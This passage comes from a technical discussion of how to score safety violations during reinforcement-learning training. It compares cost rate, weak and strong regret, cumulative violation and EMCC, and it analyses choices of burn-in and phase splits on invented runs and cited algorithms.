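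$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a^{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a^{\text{safe}}$$

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. The blend also reduces exploratory noise as the state nears that boundary.

On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an algorithm with no safety mechanism committed an average of 74 violations. AutoSafe and a filter that switches abruptly to a safe controller both committed none, so violation counts give no reason to prefer either. Cao and colleagues also asked the agent to move the cart 0.1 or 0.2 metres away from the point the safe controller steers towards. The abrupt filter's intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while AutoSafe's weight on the safe action kept falling. An agent that still needs frequent interventions at the end of training may be unsafe if someone removes the filter.

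Interventions are only a rough measure of attempted violations. Filters usually act before the agent reaches the safety boundary, so some of the actions they replace would have been harmless, and AutoSafe slightly alters almost every action. To count attempts properly, the evaluator has to replay the proposed actions in the simulator with the filter off.

Filters can also fail. On a simulated four-legged robot, Cao and colleagues recorded about 17,500 violations with a filter that solves an optimisation problem at each step, compared with about 1,900 without a filter. They report that the problem often had no solution near the safety boundary. A learned filter may also be wrong at first. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of episodes with a violation was slightly higher early in training, before the filter had learned which actions to block,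 then fell to nearly zero.

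## Scores that cover the whole training run

A log of this kind records the cost of every step, but researchers usually reduce it to one number for the whole run. The common scores differ mainly in how they count cost below the limit, which determines whether a cautious episode can offset a dangerous one.

### Total cost and cost rate

The simplest score adds up the cost of all N steps of training:

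$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

When an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0, the total cost is the number of violations, but with graded costs it is not a count. In one walking task in *CRAX*, the cost grows with the square of how far a foot reaches into a hazard zone. A foot 30% of the way from the edge to the centre has 9% of the cost of a foot at the centre, so eleven such steps add up to about the same cost as one step at the centre. The evaluator also has to decide how to score a step that breaks several rules at once. In the benchmark tasks of Ray and colleagues, such a step has a cost of 1 however many hazards the robot touches, although their software can also add up the separate costs.

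Longer runs usually have larger totals, so Ray and colleagues divide by the number of steps to get the cost rate:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

In the three invented runs, the mean cost per episode falls from 200 to 10 in run A, stays at 40 in run B and alternates between 0 and 50 in run C. If each of the ten blocks holds 100 episodes, a run lasts a million steps. Run A has a mean cost of 43 per episode over the whole run, so it has 43,000 unsafe steps and a cost rate of 0.043. Run B has 40,000 unsafe steps and a cost rate of 0.040, and run C has 25,000 and 0.025.

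The cost rate ρ times the average episode length equals the average cost per episode. The average training episode therefore satisfied the constraint if this product is at most the limit d, and Ray and colleagues like the cost rate because it allows this simple test. With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, the largest acceptable cost rate is 0.025. Run C has exactly this rate, so it passes, even though half of its episodes cost twice the limit.

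Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "potentially controversial". They argue that a rate is directly linked to harm, is more intuitive than a total, and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. But a longer run can have a lower rate and still contain more violations. An agent with a cost rate of 0.020 over two million steps takes 40,000 unsafe steps, compared with 25,000 in run C.

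They concede that a much longer run could "average away" early harm. If run A continued with a cost of 10 per episode, its cost rate would fall to 0.025 by the end of block 22, and the run would pass the test for the average episode despite the 37,000 unsafe steps in its first four blocks.

To compare results across tasks, Ray and colleagues also divide an agent's cost rate by that of an unconstrained agent trained on the same task. A result of 0.25 means that the agent took a quarter as many unsafe steps per training step as the unconstrained agent. The ratio depends on how often the unconstrained agent acts unsafely, so two papers that use different unconstrained agents can report different ratios for the same behaviour.

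### Counting only the excess

Every unsafe step raises the cost rate, even in an episode that stays within the limit. This fits Ray and colleagues' view that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. For example, if each unsafe step scratches a robot, 20 unsafe steps leave 20 scratches whether the limit is 15 or 25.

Their reason for having a limit supports the opposite choice. Safety requirements, they write, generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the limit d marks that point. An episode with a cost of 10 is then no better than one with a cost of 20, and a score that separates them rewards caution nobody asked for. An evaluator who accepts this argument can count only the excess cost. If $J_k$ is the expected cost of the policy that acts in episode k, the summed excess over K episodes is

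$$E_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(J_k - d,\; 0)$$

Run A exceeds the limit by 175, 75 and 25 in its first three blocks and does not exceed it afterwards. Its summed excess is 275 if each block is counted once. With 100 episodes in a block, the sum over episodes is 27,500.

The right sum depends on how the designer chose d. If a robot's joints tolerate 25 small shocks per trip without wear, only the excess over 25 matters. If the designer would prefer no shocks but accepted 25 because the robot couldn't do its job with fewer, every shock counts as harm and the results should include the total. *CRAX* sets the same default limit of 25 for eight different tasks, so the number is probably a convention rather than a measured tolerance, which is a reason to report the total next to the excess.

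*CRAX* measures how far a method goes over the limit during training with a score called cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episode cost measured after t steps of training, which runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$. The integral adds up the excess over the limit d, dividing by $T_1 - T_0$ gives the average excess, and dividing by d expresses that average as a share of the limit. A value of 0 means the measured cost never went over the limit, and 0.5 means the excess averaged half the limit across training. Run A has an average excess of 27.5 per episode, so its cumulative violation is 1.10.

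Dividing by d makes scores comparable between tasks with the same limit, as in *CRAX*. When the limits differ, dividing by d can change the ranking. The table shows the three runs' scores against the limits of 15, 25 and 35 that *CRAX* uses in a separate experiment, with the runs' costs unchanged.

| Limit d | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
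| 35 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Run B looks worse than run C at the two lower limits but better at the highest, because its steady cost of 40 is only slightly over that limit. Very small limits produce very large scores. With the limit of 0.1 that Achiam set for his apple-collecting robot, an agent that hits one bomb per episode has a cumulative violation of 9. With a limit of zero, the natural choice for collisions with people, the score is undefined.

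The score also depends on where $\hat{C}(t)$ comes from. *CRAX* describes it as the evaluated cost of the policy. If the evaluation switches off exploratory randomness, the score leaves out violations caused by that randomness. The same formula also works with costs from the training episodes themselves, so papers that report cumulative violation should state which costs they used.

### When a safe episode cancels an unsafe one

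Theorists who study learning under constraints add up the distance from the limit episode by episode, and some of them leave out the maximum. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that chooses a policy before each of K episodes in an unknown environment. They define two kinds of violation regret, which later work calls weak and strong:

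$$R^{\text{weak}}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad R^{\text{strong}}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(J_k - d,\; 0)$$

Strong regret sums the amounts by which episodes exceed the cost limit. Weak regret sums the signed differences from the limit, so if the limit is 25, an episode with a cost of 0 contributes −25 and cancels an episode with a cost of 50. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". If there are several constraints, they compute the sum for each and report the largest.

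| Score | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 100 episodes per block | 43,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Weak regret, each block counted once | 180 | 150 | 0 |
| Strong regret, each block counted once | 275 | 150 | 125 |
| Cumulative violation | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Run A comes last on every line, although it ends with the safest policy.

When all episodes are equally long, weak regret gives no information beyond the cost rate. Run A's average cost per episode is 18 over the limit, so its weak regret over ten blocks is 180. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large oscillations in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady run, though it is "clearly less desirable". This happens because low-cost episodes cancel out high-cost ones. A steady run with a cost of 25 throughout would match run C on cost rate and weak regret, but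 its strong regret would be 0, compared with 125 for run C.

The gap between strong and weak regret is the allowance a run leaves unused in its safe episodes. For run A, the gap is 5 in block 4 and 15 in each of the next six blocks, a total of 95. Run A's safe behaviour at the end therefore cancels about a third of its early excess under weak regret. Run B never goes below the limit, so its two regrets are equal.

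Strong regret reveals an oscillation only if the cost crosses the limit. A run that alternated between 30 and 50 would have a strong regret of 150, the same as run B, because both costs are over the limit of 25.

The same cancellation affects reward. An unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, and its negative reward regret then offsets the positive regret from episodes in which the agent earned too little. An algorithm can therefore have low weak regret on both measures while it switches between unsafe policies and overly cautious ones.

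### Why many algorithms come with only a weak guarantee

Efroni and colleagues analyse four algorithms and prove the strong kind of guarantee for two of them. These two keep a model of the environment and, before each episode, compute the best constrained policy under optimistic assumptions that still fit the data. Their strong regret grows no faster than the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the summed excess is about ten times as large, and the average excess per episode tends to zero.

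The other two algorithms penalise each unit of cost by a Lagrange multiplier λ, which they raise after an episode over the limit and lower after an episode under it. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak regret of these algorithms, and they left open whether a stronger result was possible. They still considered the algorithms worth analysing because many practical methods work this way.

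A simplified version of the argument shows why the weak guarantee comes easily. Suppose that λ starts at zero and that after each episode the algorithm sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d)\big)$$

where η is a small step size. Each update changes λ by at least η times the signed excess, because replacing a negative value with zero can only increase it. Adding up all K updates gives

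$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}$$

The left-hand side is the weak regret. If λ stays below some fixed level and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, the weak regret grows no faster than √K. The full proofs must also handle errors in the estimated costs. But the inequality does not limit individual episodes. If an algorithm with η = 0.01 produced run C and updated λ once per block, λ would alternate between 0 and 0.25. The inequality would always cap the weak regret at 25, while the strong regret would grow by 25 every second block.

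In practice, updating the multiplier λ this way tends to cause oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that λ works like a running total of past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the agent starts to take risks again. They observed this cycle throughout training in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200.

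Their remedy comes from control engineering. The price also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing, which damped the oscillations on the same task. They state the aim as a limit on every policy in the sequence:

$$J_m \le d \quad \text{for all } m = 0, 1, \dots, k$$

where $J_m$ is the expected cost of policy m. A run meets this condition exactly when its strong regret is zero. Since many applications can accept some violations in return for reward, Stooke and colleagues also introduce a "constraint figure of merit" for comparing methods that don't meet it.

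### Algorithms with a strong guarantee

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, answered the open question for environments with a finite number of states. They point out that an algorithm that is unsafe in every other episode can have a weak regret of zero, because safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. In their example, driving very carefully today does not make up for driving into a wall yesterday. They argue that the cancellations come from real oscillations in the algorithms, not from a flaw in the earlier proofs.

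Their algorithm modifies the Lagrangian method by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and shrinking λ by a small fraction at every update, so that old violations gradually stop affecting λ. Both changes damp the oscillation. The algorithm's strong regret grows no faster than K to the power 0.93.

An exponent so close to 1 gives a weak guarantee. The bound on the average excess per episode falls like K to the power −0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when the bound on the total excess grows like √K. Even so, the result means the algorithm cannot keep violating the limit at the same rate for ever.

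Müller and colleagues also explain that if a run's strong regret, its summed excess, is R, at most R/ε episodes can be over the limit by ε or more. Run A has a summed excess of 275, so at most three of its blocks can be over by 75 or more, and two are. Run C's weak regret of zero gives no such bound, and half its blocks are over by 25. Müller and colleagues don't promise safety in every episode, because their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment.

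They tested the algorithm in a small, randomly generated environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the constraint conflict with the reward because otherwise an agent can satisfy it easily and no oscillation appears. They ran each algorithm with six settings and report the results from the best one, averaged over five runs.

The ordinary price method kept violating the limit throughout training, while the new method settled on a safe policy. The ordinary method had better weak regret and the new one had better strong regret, so choosing by weak regret would have meant picking the method that kept violating the limit. The ordinary method's weak reward regret could even be negative, meaning it earned more reward on average than any safe policy could. Changing the learning rate affected how often the ordinary method oscillated, but not the size of the oscillations.

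The test environment is tiny, and its design provokes the problem, so it can't show how common such reversals are in larger tasks. Müller and colleagues also chose the settings by experiment, because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the values from their theorem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two regrets can rank algorithms differently on safety, but it doesn't test the 0.93 bound.

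Other algorithms with strong guarantees need a lot of computation. According to Müller and colleagues, an algorithm that Müller and others published in 2023 was the first of the related "dual" type with a strong guarantee, but it was not efficient to compute. A price method that Ghosh and others published in 2024 has a running time that grows exponentially.

A smaller exponent in a newer paper does not always mean a better guarantee. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, study agents that must learn for themselves which features of their observations matter. They prove that cumulative constraint violation grows no faster than K to the power 0.75. This looks like an improvement on 0.93, but in terms of costs their definition is

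$$\text{Violation}(K) = \max\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d),\; 0\Big)$$

The maximum comes after the sum over episodes, so safe episodes still cancel unsafe ones and run C has a violation of zero. The result is a bound on weak regret.

Their violation score also leaves out part of the training. In each round, the algorithm runs its current policy for one full episode. It also collects extra data, twice for every step of the episode, by following the previous policy up to that step and then taking a random action. Liu and colleagues state that only the full episode counts towards the violation. Their main test task has six-step episodes, a cost limit of 1 per episode, and three actions, one of which costs 1. If the algorithm ran there exactly as in the theory, 42 of the 48 steps in each round would go uncounted, and the 12 random actions among them could add a cost of up to 4 per round.

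| Type of algorithm | Regret with a guarantee | Growth with K | Episodes needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based planning (Efroni and colleagues) | Strong | K^0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Price on cost (Efroni and colleagues) | Weak | K^0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Price on cost with damping (Müller and colleagues) | Strong | K^0.93 | About 20,000 times as many |
| Price on cost with learned features (Liu and colleagues) | Weak | K^0.75 | 16 times as many |

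All four are upper bounds that ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and the algorithms may do much better in practice.

### Averaging before or after taking the maximum

Evaluators face the same choice when they compute excess from a log, because they can't observe the expected cost $J_k$ and have to estimate it by averaging the costs of several episodes. A wide average lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. The next table gives the summed excess of the three runs when the evaluator averages over one, two, five or all ten blocks before comparing the average with the limit.

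| Costs averaged over | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 275 | 150 | 125 |
| 2 blocks | 270 | 150 | 0 |
| 5 blocks | 255 | 150 | 25 |
| All 10 blocks | 180 | 150 | 0 |

The last row gives the weak regret. Run C's score falls from 125 to zero as soon as the averaging window covers one full oscillation, while run A's score changes little until the window covers the whole run.

Very narrow windows cause the opposite error. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half, purely by chance. Its expected cost equals the limit of 25, so its true excess is zero. An evaluator who measures the excess in each episode separately finds an average excess of 12.5 and a cumulative violation of 0.50. Run C has the same score, even though its policies change from block to block and this policy never changes.

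Averaging over n episodes first reduces the false excess to roughly 0.4 times the standard deviation divided by √n. With the standard deviation of 25 here, 100 episodes reduce the false excess to about 1, or 0.04 on the scale of cumulative violation. Constrained algorithms often settle close to the limit, because allowing a little more cost usually allows a little more reward. Small positive scores are therefore normal even for a method that complies.

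Infrequent measurement can also mislead. If a researcher measured run C in every second block, its cumulative violation would be either 0 or 1.00, depending on which block came first. The window should be long enough to average out chance and shorter than any oscillation in the cost. Computing the score with two or three window widths shows whether the result depends on the width. If the designer's limit applies to each episode rather than to the expected cost, the evaluator should subtract it from each episode's cost separately, and in that case the 12.5 is a real excess.

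### A ranking that changes when training continues

Whole-run scores also depend on when training stops. Suppose that after block 10, run A continues with a cost of 10 per episode, run B continues with a cost of 40, and run C keeps alternating. The table counts each block once.

| Training stops after block | Total cost: A, B, C | Strong regret: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 430, 400, 250 | 275, 150, 125 |
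| 11 | 440, 440, 250 | 275, 165, 125 |
| 12 | 450, 480, 300 | 275, 180, 150 |
| 18 | 510, 720, 450 | 275, 270, 225 |
| 19 | 520, 760, 450 | 275, 285, 225 |
| 24 | 570, 960, 600 | 275, 360, 300 |

The totals of runs A and B tie at block 11, and from block 12 run A has the lower total. Neither agent's behaviour changes at that point. After the first three blocks, run A's total is 230 higher than run B's. This difference falls by 20 in block 4 and by 30 in every later block, so it takes seven more blocks to reach zero.

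Run A's strong regret becomes lower than run B's only at block 19, because staying below the limit does not reduce this score. Run A has the highest value on both scores at block 10 and the lowest on both by block 24.

The cost rate has the same problem as total cost, since runs of equal length rank in the same order on both. As training goes on, the cost rate approaches that of the late policy, which is 0.010 for run A and 0.040 for run B. It therefore mostly measures violations made early in learning if the run is short, and the policy the agent settled on if the run is very long.

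Ray and colleagues compare cost rates only between agents that satisfy the constraint and trained for the same number of steps. The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but its size can still decide which agent scores better. In a simulator, the budget often reflects computing time or convention, whereas on a real robot the length of training may be part of the plan. If the owner will stop after block 10 regardless, the total at block 10 is the harm that training will do, and run A's later progress does not affect it.

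A guarantee that holds at every stopping point doesn't remove the problem if it covers only weak regret. Efroni and colleagues prove such guarantees for their two price-based algorithms. Run C would satisfy such a guarantee wherever training stopped, because its running weak regret goes −25, 0, −25, 0 and never rises above zero. A plot of total cost and summed excess against training steps is more informative than any single score, because readers can find the crossing points and read the totals for any training length.

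## Splitting the run into early and late phases

Run A has the highest total cost and the largest summed excess of the three runs because of its first three blocks. Without them, its mean episode cost is about 11, well within the limit of 25. Splitting a run separates early failures from lasting ones only if the split is made where learning ends, and training logs don't record that point.

### Five ways to draw the line

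The easiest rule is to cut the run into equal parts, such as halves or thirds, and score each part. This assumes that the length of a run reflects how long the agent takes to learn, but run length often depends on convention or the computing budget. Run A has a mean cost of 76 in its first half and 10 in its second. If it continued for ten more blocks at a cost of 10, the mean for the first half would fall to 43, although the agent's early behaviour would be the same. A researcher could therefore lower the early score just by training for longer.

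Another common choice is a fixed burn-in, an initial part of training that the researcher leaves out of the score. This assumes that all the algorithms compared have finished learning by the same step. If an algorithm does its most dangerous exploring before the cut, the score leaves out those violations. A researcher who has already seen the cost curves can also choose the cut that favours the algorithm they prefer. The table shows how much the choice of cut affects the scores of the three invented runs.

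| Blocks discarded | Blocks over the limit: A | B | C | Mean cost of the remaining blocks: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 43, 40, 25 |
| 1 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 26, 40, 28 |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 16, 40, 25 |
| 3 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 11, 40, 29 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 10, 40, 25 |

Run A has a clean record only if the researcher discards at least three blocks. Run C's mean cost meets the limit when the researcher discards an even number of blocks and exceeds it when the number is odd. Only run B, whose cost never changes, gives the same result for every cut. To guard against choosing a cut for the result it gives, researchers can fix the cut before the runs start and also report results for two or three others.

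A rolling window removes the need to choose a cut in advance. At every point in training, the evaluator averages the cost over the last few blocks, and the late phase begins when this average comes within the limit. The method assumes that the cost hardly changes within one window, and it lags when the cost does change. Run A comes within the limit in block 4, but its two-block average does so in block 5 and its three-block average in block 6. Run C's two-block average is always 25, so the evaluator would treat the run as settled from the start.

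Researchers can also remove early violations without declaring a cutoff, by filtering outliers. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, compares algorithms by their largest violation in training and by how often their cost stays below the limit. PPO-Lag, a popular method that adds a penalty for cost, had the largest extremes. But the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If run A continued to block 20 at a cost of 10, its mean block cost would be 26.5 with a standard deviation of 45, and this filter would delete the first block, which had a cost of 200. The filter also deletes rare disasters. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 10, the largest cost left in the data is 10.

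Under a convergence rule, the early phase ends when the agent seems to have stopped learning. If the researcher judges this by the cost, the late score becomes circular. Suppose the late phase starts once the cost has stayed within the limit for two blocks. Run A then has a clean record from block 6 onwards because its late phase could not start until it had become safe. Runs B and C never reach a late phase, so a table that covers only converged runs would omit the two unsafe ones. Judging convergence by reward is better, for example by requiring the reward to change by less than 5% over several blocks. But an algorithm can pass this test by reducing the size of its updates until the policy stops changing, whether or not the agent has learned about the hazard.

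The remaining option is to detect a change in the violation rate statistically. For each possible split after block k, the evaluator calculates the mean cost on either side and adds up the squared distances of the blocks from their own side's mean:

$$S(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(x_i-\bar{x}_{\text{before}}\right)^2 + \sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\left(x_i-\bar{x}_{\text{after}}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the mean episode cost in block i, n is the number of blocks, and the best split is the one with the smallest S(k). For run A, the sum is 35,010 with no split, and about 7,620, 6,390 and 11,750 for splits after blocks 1, 2 and 3. The best split is therefore after block 2, which puts block 3, with a cost of 50, in the late phase. The method assumes that the cost jumps from one level to another, but run A improves gradually, so no split describes it well.

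Some split always comes out best, even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator needs to test whether the best split reflects a real change. One way is to shuffle the blocks many times and count how often a shuffled run splits at least as well as the real one. For run A, this happens only when the two highest-cost blocks land together at the start or the end, which has a probability of 2 in 45, or 4.4%. Every shuffled version of run C splits at least as well as the original, so the test gives no evidence of a change. Using single episodes instead of blocks provides much more data, but neighbouring episodes come from nearly identical policies, so the shuffling test finds changes too easily.

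A researcher can still move the line between the phases by allowing more than one change or by fitting a different statistical model. The violation rate may also have dropped because the training schedule reduced exploratory noise at that point. In that case, the line marks where noise began causing fewer violations, and the agent may have learned nothing new about the hazard.

### The longest unbroken violation

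After drawing the line, the evaluator has to choose what to measure on each side of it. Eckel and colleagues divide training into thirds and measure how long the agent stays unsafe without a break. They illustrate the idea with two paths that have similar total costs. The longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other, and they consider the longer stretch more harmful. They call their measure expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, and calculate it in five steps:

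1. Choose a part of training: the first third, the second or the last.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Group the episodes into rollouts, the batches that the agent collects between updates of its policy, and keep the highest value in each rollout.
4. Of these values, keep only the highest share α.
5. Average the values that remain.

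For example, if a rollout has three 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe stretches are 8, 3 and 0 steps, its value is 8/50, or 0.16. Eckel and colleagues report results with α = 0.1, so their scores describe only the worst tenth of rollouts in each third. A score of 0.5 means that, on average, the worst episode in each of those rollouts was unsafe for half its length without a break.

The experiments covered five algorithms, with three random seeds each. Two of them, TRPO-Lag and CPO, are on-policy, meaning they learn only from the newest batch of episodes. The other three, SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC, are off-policy and learn from stored past steps. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag penalise safety cost, while WCSAC tries to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average.

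Some tests used Circle2D, a set of tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more the closer it gets to the centre. The best safe position is in a corridor on the far side of the zone, so the agent has to find its way round the edge. At higher levels the zone has other openings, which are safe but lead to worse positions. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. The other tests used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark, with a cost limit of 25.

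EMCC and the cost rate disagreed in several comparisons.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in each third | Episode cost of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 | TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.7 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 | SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |
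| SafetyPointGoal1 | CPO | 0.01 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 42.6 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 0.06 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 57.1 |

On level 3 of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC took unsafe steps equally often, but WCSAC's worst violations lasted more than twice as long as CPO's in the final third of the run. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy exceeds the limit, while WCSAC's has almost no violations, so a low score late in the run does not guarantee a safe final policy.

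On SafetyPointCircle1, SAC-Lag took about twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lag but in shorter stretches. Whether it was safer depends on the hazard. Long stretches matter more if damage builds up while the agent stays in the unsafe zone, as when a motor overheats. If each unsafe step does the same harm, the cost rate is the better measure, and by that measure SAC-Lag was worse.

The comparison between on-policy and off-policy algorithms is also uneven. The on-policy algorithms collected ten episodes per rollout on Circle2D and 20 on SafetyPointCircle1, while the off-policy algorithms collected one. The worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. If all the episodes in a third of training were statistically alike, the worst tenth of ten-episode rollouts would reflect roughly the worst 1% of episodes, while the worst tenth of one-episode rollouts would reflect the worst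 10%. CPO therefore beat WCSAC on Circle2D even though this grouping put it at a disadvantage, but part of TRPO-Lag's high score on SafetyPointCircle1 may come from the grouping. The results tables average only three seeds and give no measure of spread, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

On levels 1 to 3 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of all five algorithms in the last third, between 0.18 and 0.22, because it had learned to walk straight through the forbidden zone. On levels 2 and 3 its final policy took 9 unsafe steps per episode, and 9 out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly its late score. The agent had learned these violations and repeated them in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC with a steady cost over the limit means that the agent has stopped exploring and settled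 on an unsafe policy.

An agent can also lower its EMCC by interrupting its violations. If it alternates between unsafe and safe steps through a 1,000-step episode, it takes 500 unsafe steps, but its longest unsafe stretch is one step and its score is 0.001. An evaluator can catch this by reporting the number of unsafe steps in each phase next to EMCC.

### How often the cost crosses the limit and how long it stays there

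A policy can also stay unsafe through many updates. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, measure this on nine benchmark tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their runs last 10 million steps, which they divide into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, with an update of the policy after each. They propose three measures:

- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs, after the first 30% of training, in which the average episode cost is over the limit.
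- **Time to safety** is e − s for a violation that begins in epoch s and ends with a return to the limit in epoch e.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it, which exposes an agent that becomes safe by giving up on the task.

Measured in blocks instead of epochs, the violation frequency of the three invented runs is 0 of 7 for A, 7 of 7 for B and 4 of 7 for C. Time to safety, counted from the start of training, is 3 blocks for run A and 1 block for each of run C's violations that ends within the run. Run C therefore seems to recover fastest, although it never settles. Run B never recovers, so it has no time to safety under this definition, and an average over finished recoveries would leave it out. Evaluators should report unfinished violations separately, with how long each had lasted when training stopped.

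Belouadah and colleagues' own method, also called CSPO, penalises cost and adds a correction whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit. The correction is weaker when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. The next table compares this method with some of the others they tested.

| Task | Algorithm | Average time to safety, in epochs | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton | CSPO | 3.7 | 104 |
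| PointButton | PPO-Lag | 5.1 | 83 |
| Humanoid | APPO | 4.2 | 135 |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 4.9 | 101 |
| Humanoid | CUP | 6.3 | 36 |

The violation counts must be counts of epochs over the limit. On another task, one algorithm has about 214 violations and an average time to safety of 21 epochs. If each were a separate violation, together they would take about 4,600 epochs, but a run has only 500.

On Humanoid, a task with a simulated walking robot, APPO recovered fastest of the three but was over the limit in almost four times as many epochs as CUP. Dividing the number of violating epochs by the time to safety gives a rough count of separate violations, about 32 for APPO and 6 for CUP. An engineer who can tolerate short lapses might still prefer APPO, but time to safety alone doesn't show how often they happen.

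Recovery time also depends on where the policy is when the violation starts. On Humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs to recover where the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy, and 6.2 where it responded strongly. Belouadah and colleagues explain that the method is designed to be cautious in the second case, to avoid overshooting and losing reward. A slow recovery can therefore be a reasonable design choice.

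The 30% burn-in removes 150 epochs, or 3 million steps, from the violation frequency. On a real machine, those steps might do most of the damage. The first violation of a run is worth reporting separately, because an average can hide its length. If an agent spends its first 100 epochs over the limit and later has 20 violations of one epoch each, the average time to safety over the whole run is under six epochs.

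### A guarantee that begins when the algorithm is ready

An evaluator has to guess when learning ends, but an algorithm can determine this from the data it collects. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that such an algorithm can confine its violations to an initial estimation phase. Their agents balance several rewards in environments with finite numbers of states and actions and episodes of H steps. The agent starts without knowing any safe policy, and the proof assumes only that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

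During the estimation phase, the agent ignores the rewards and tries to reduce its costs. In each episode it gives more weight to the constraints it is meeting least comfortably and adjusts its policy to lower the weighted cost. It also keeps a running total of its slack, which for a single constraint is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(d - C_k\right)$$

where $C_k$ is the cost observed in episode k and d is the cost limit. By luck alone, this total could be positive by an amount that grows like √t. The phase therefore ends only when the total exceeds a threshold that also grows like √t.

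A short calculation shows why the phase has to end. Suppose the best available policy has an expected cost that is ϱ below the limit. While learning, the agent loses some slack compared with that policy, but this loss grows only like √t, so its total slack is at least $\varrho t - a\sqrt{t}$ for some constant a. If the threshold is $b\sqrt{t}$, the total passes it at the latest when

$$t \ge \left(\frac{a+b}{\varrho}\right)^2$$

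The length of the phase therefore does not grow with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the available slack can make the phase four times as long.

The algorithm then builds a safe policy that, in each episode, follows one policy chosen at random from those already tried. Some of these may have been unsafe, but their average cost is below the limit. The main part of training uses this mixture as a fallback. Whenever the new policy might be unsafe under pessimistic cost estimates, the agent follows the fallback in a large enough share of episodes to stay within the limit.

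Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy after the estimation phase is safe, meaning that its expected cost is within the limit. Individual later episodes can still exceed the limit. When the limit applies to the cost of a whole episode, the total violation over the run is at most H, the number of steps in an episode, times the number of episodes in the estimation phase. An episode can't exceed its limit by more than H, so the agent could behave as badly as possible in every episode of the phase and still satisfy the bound.

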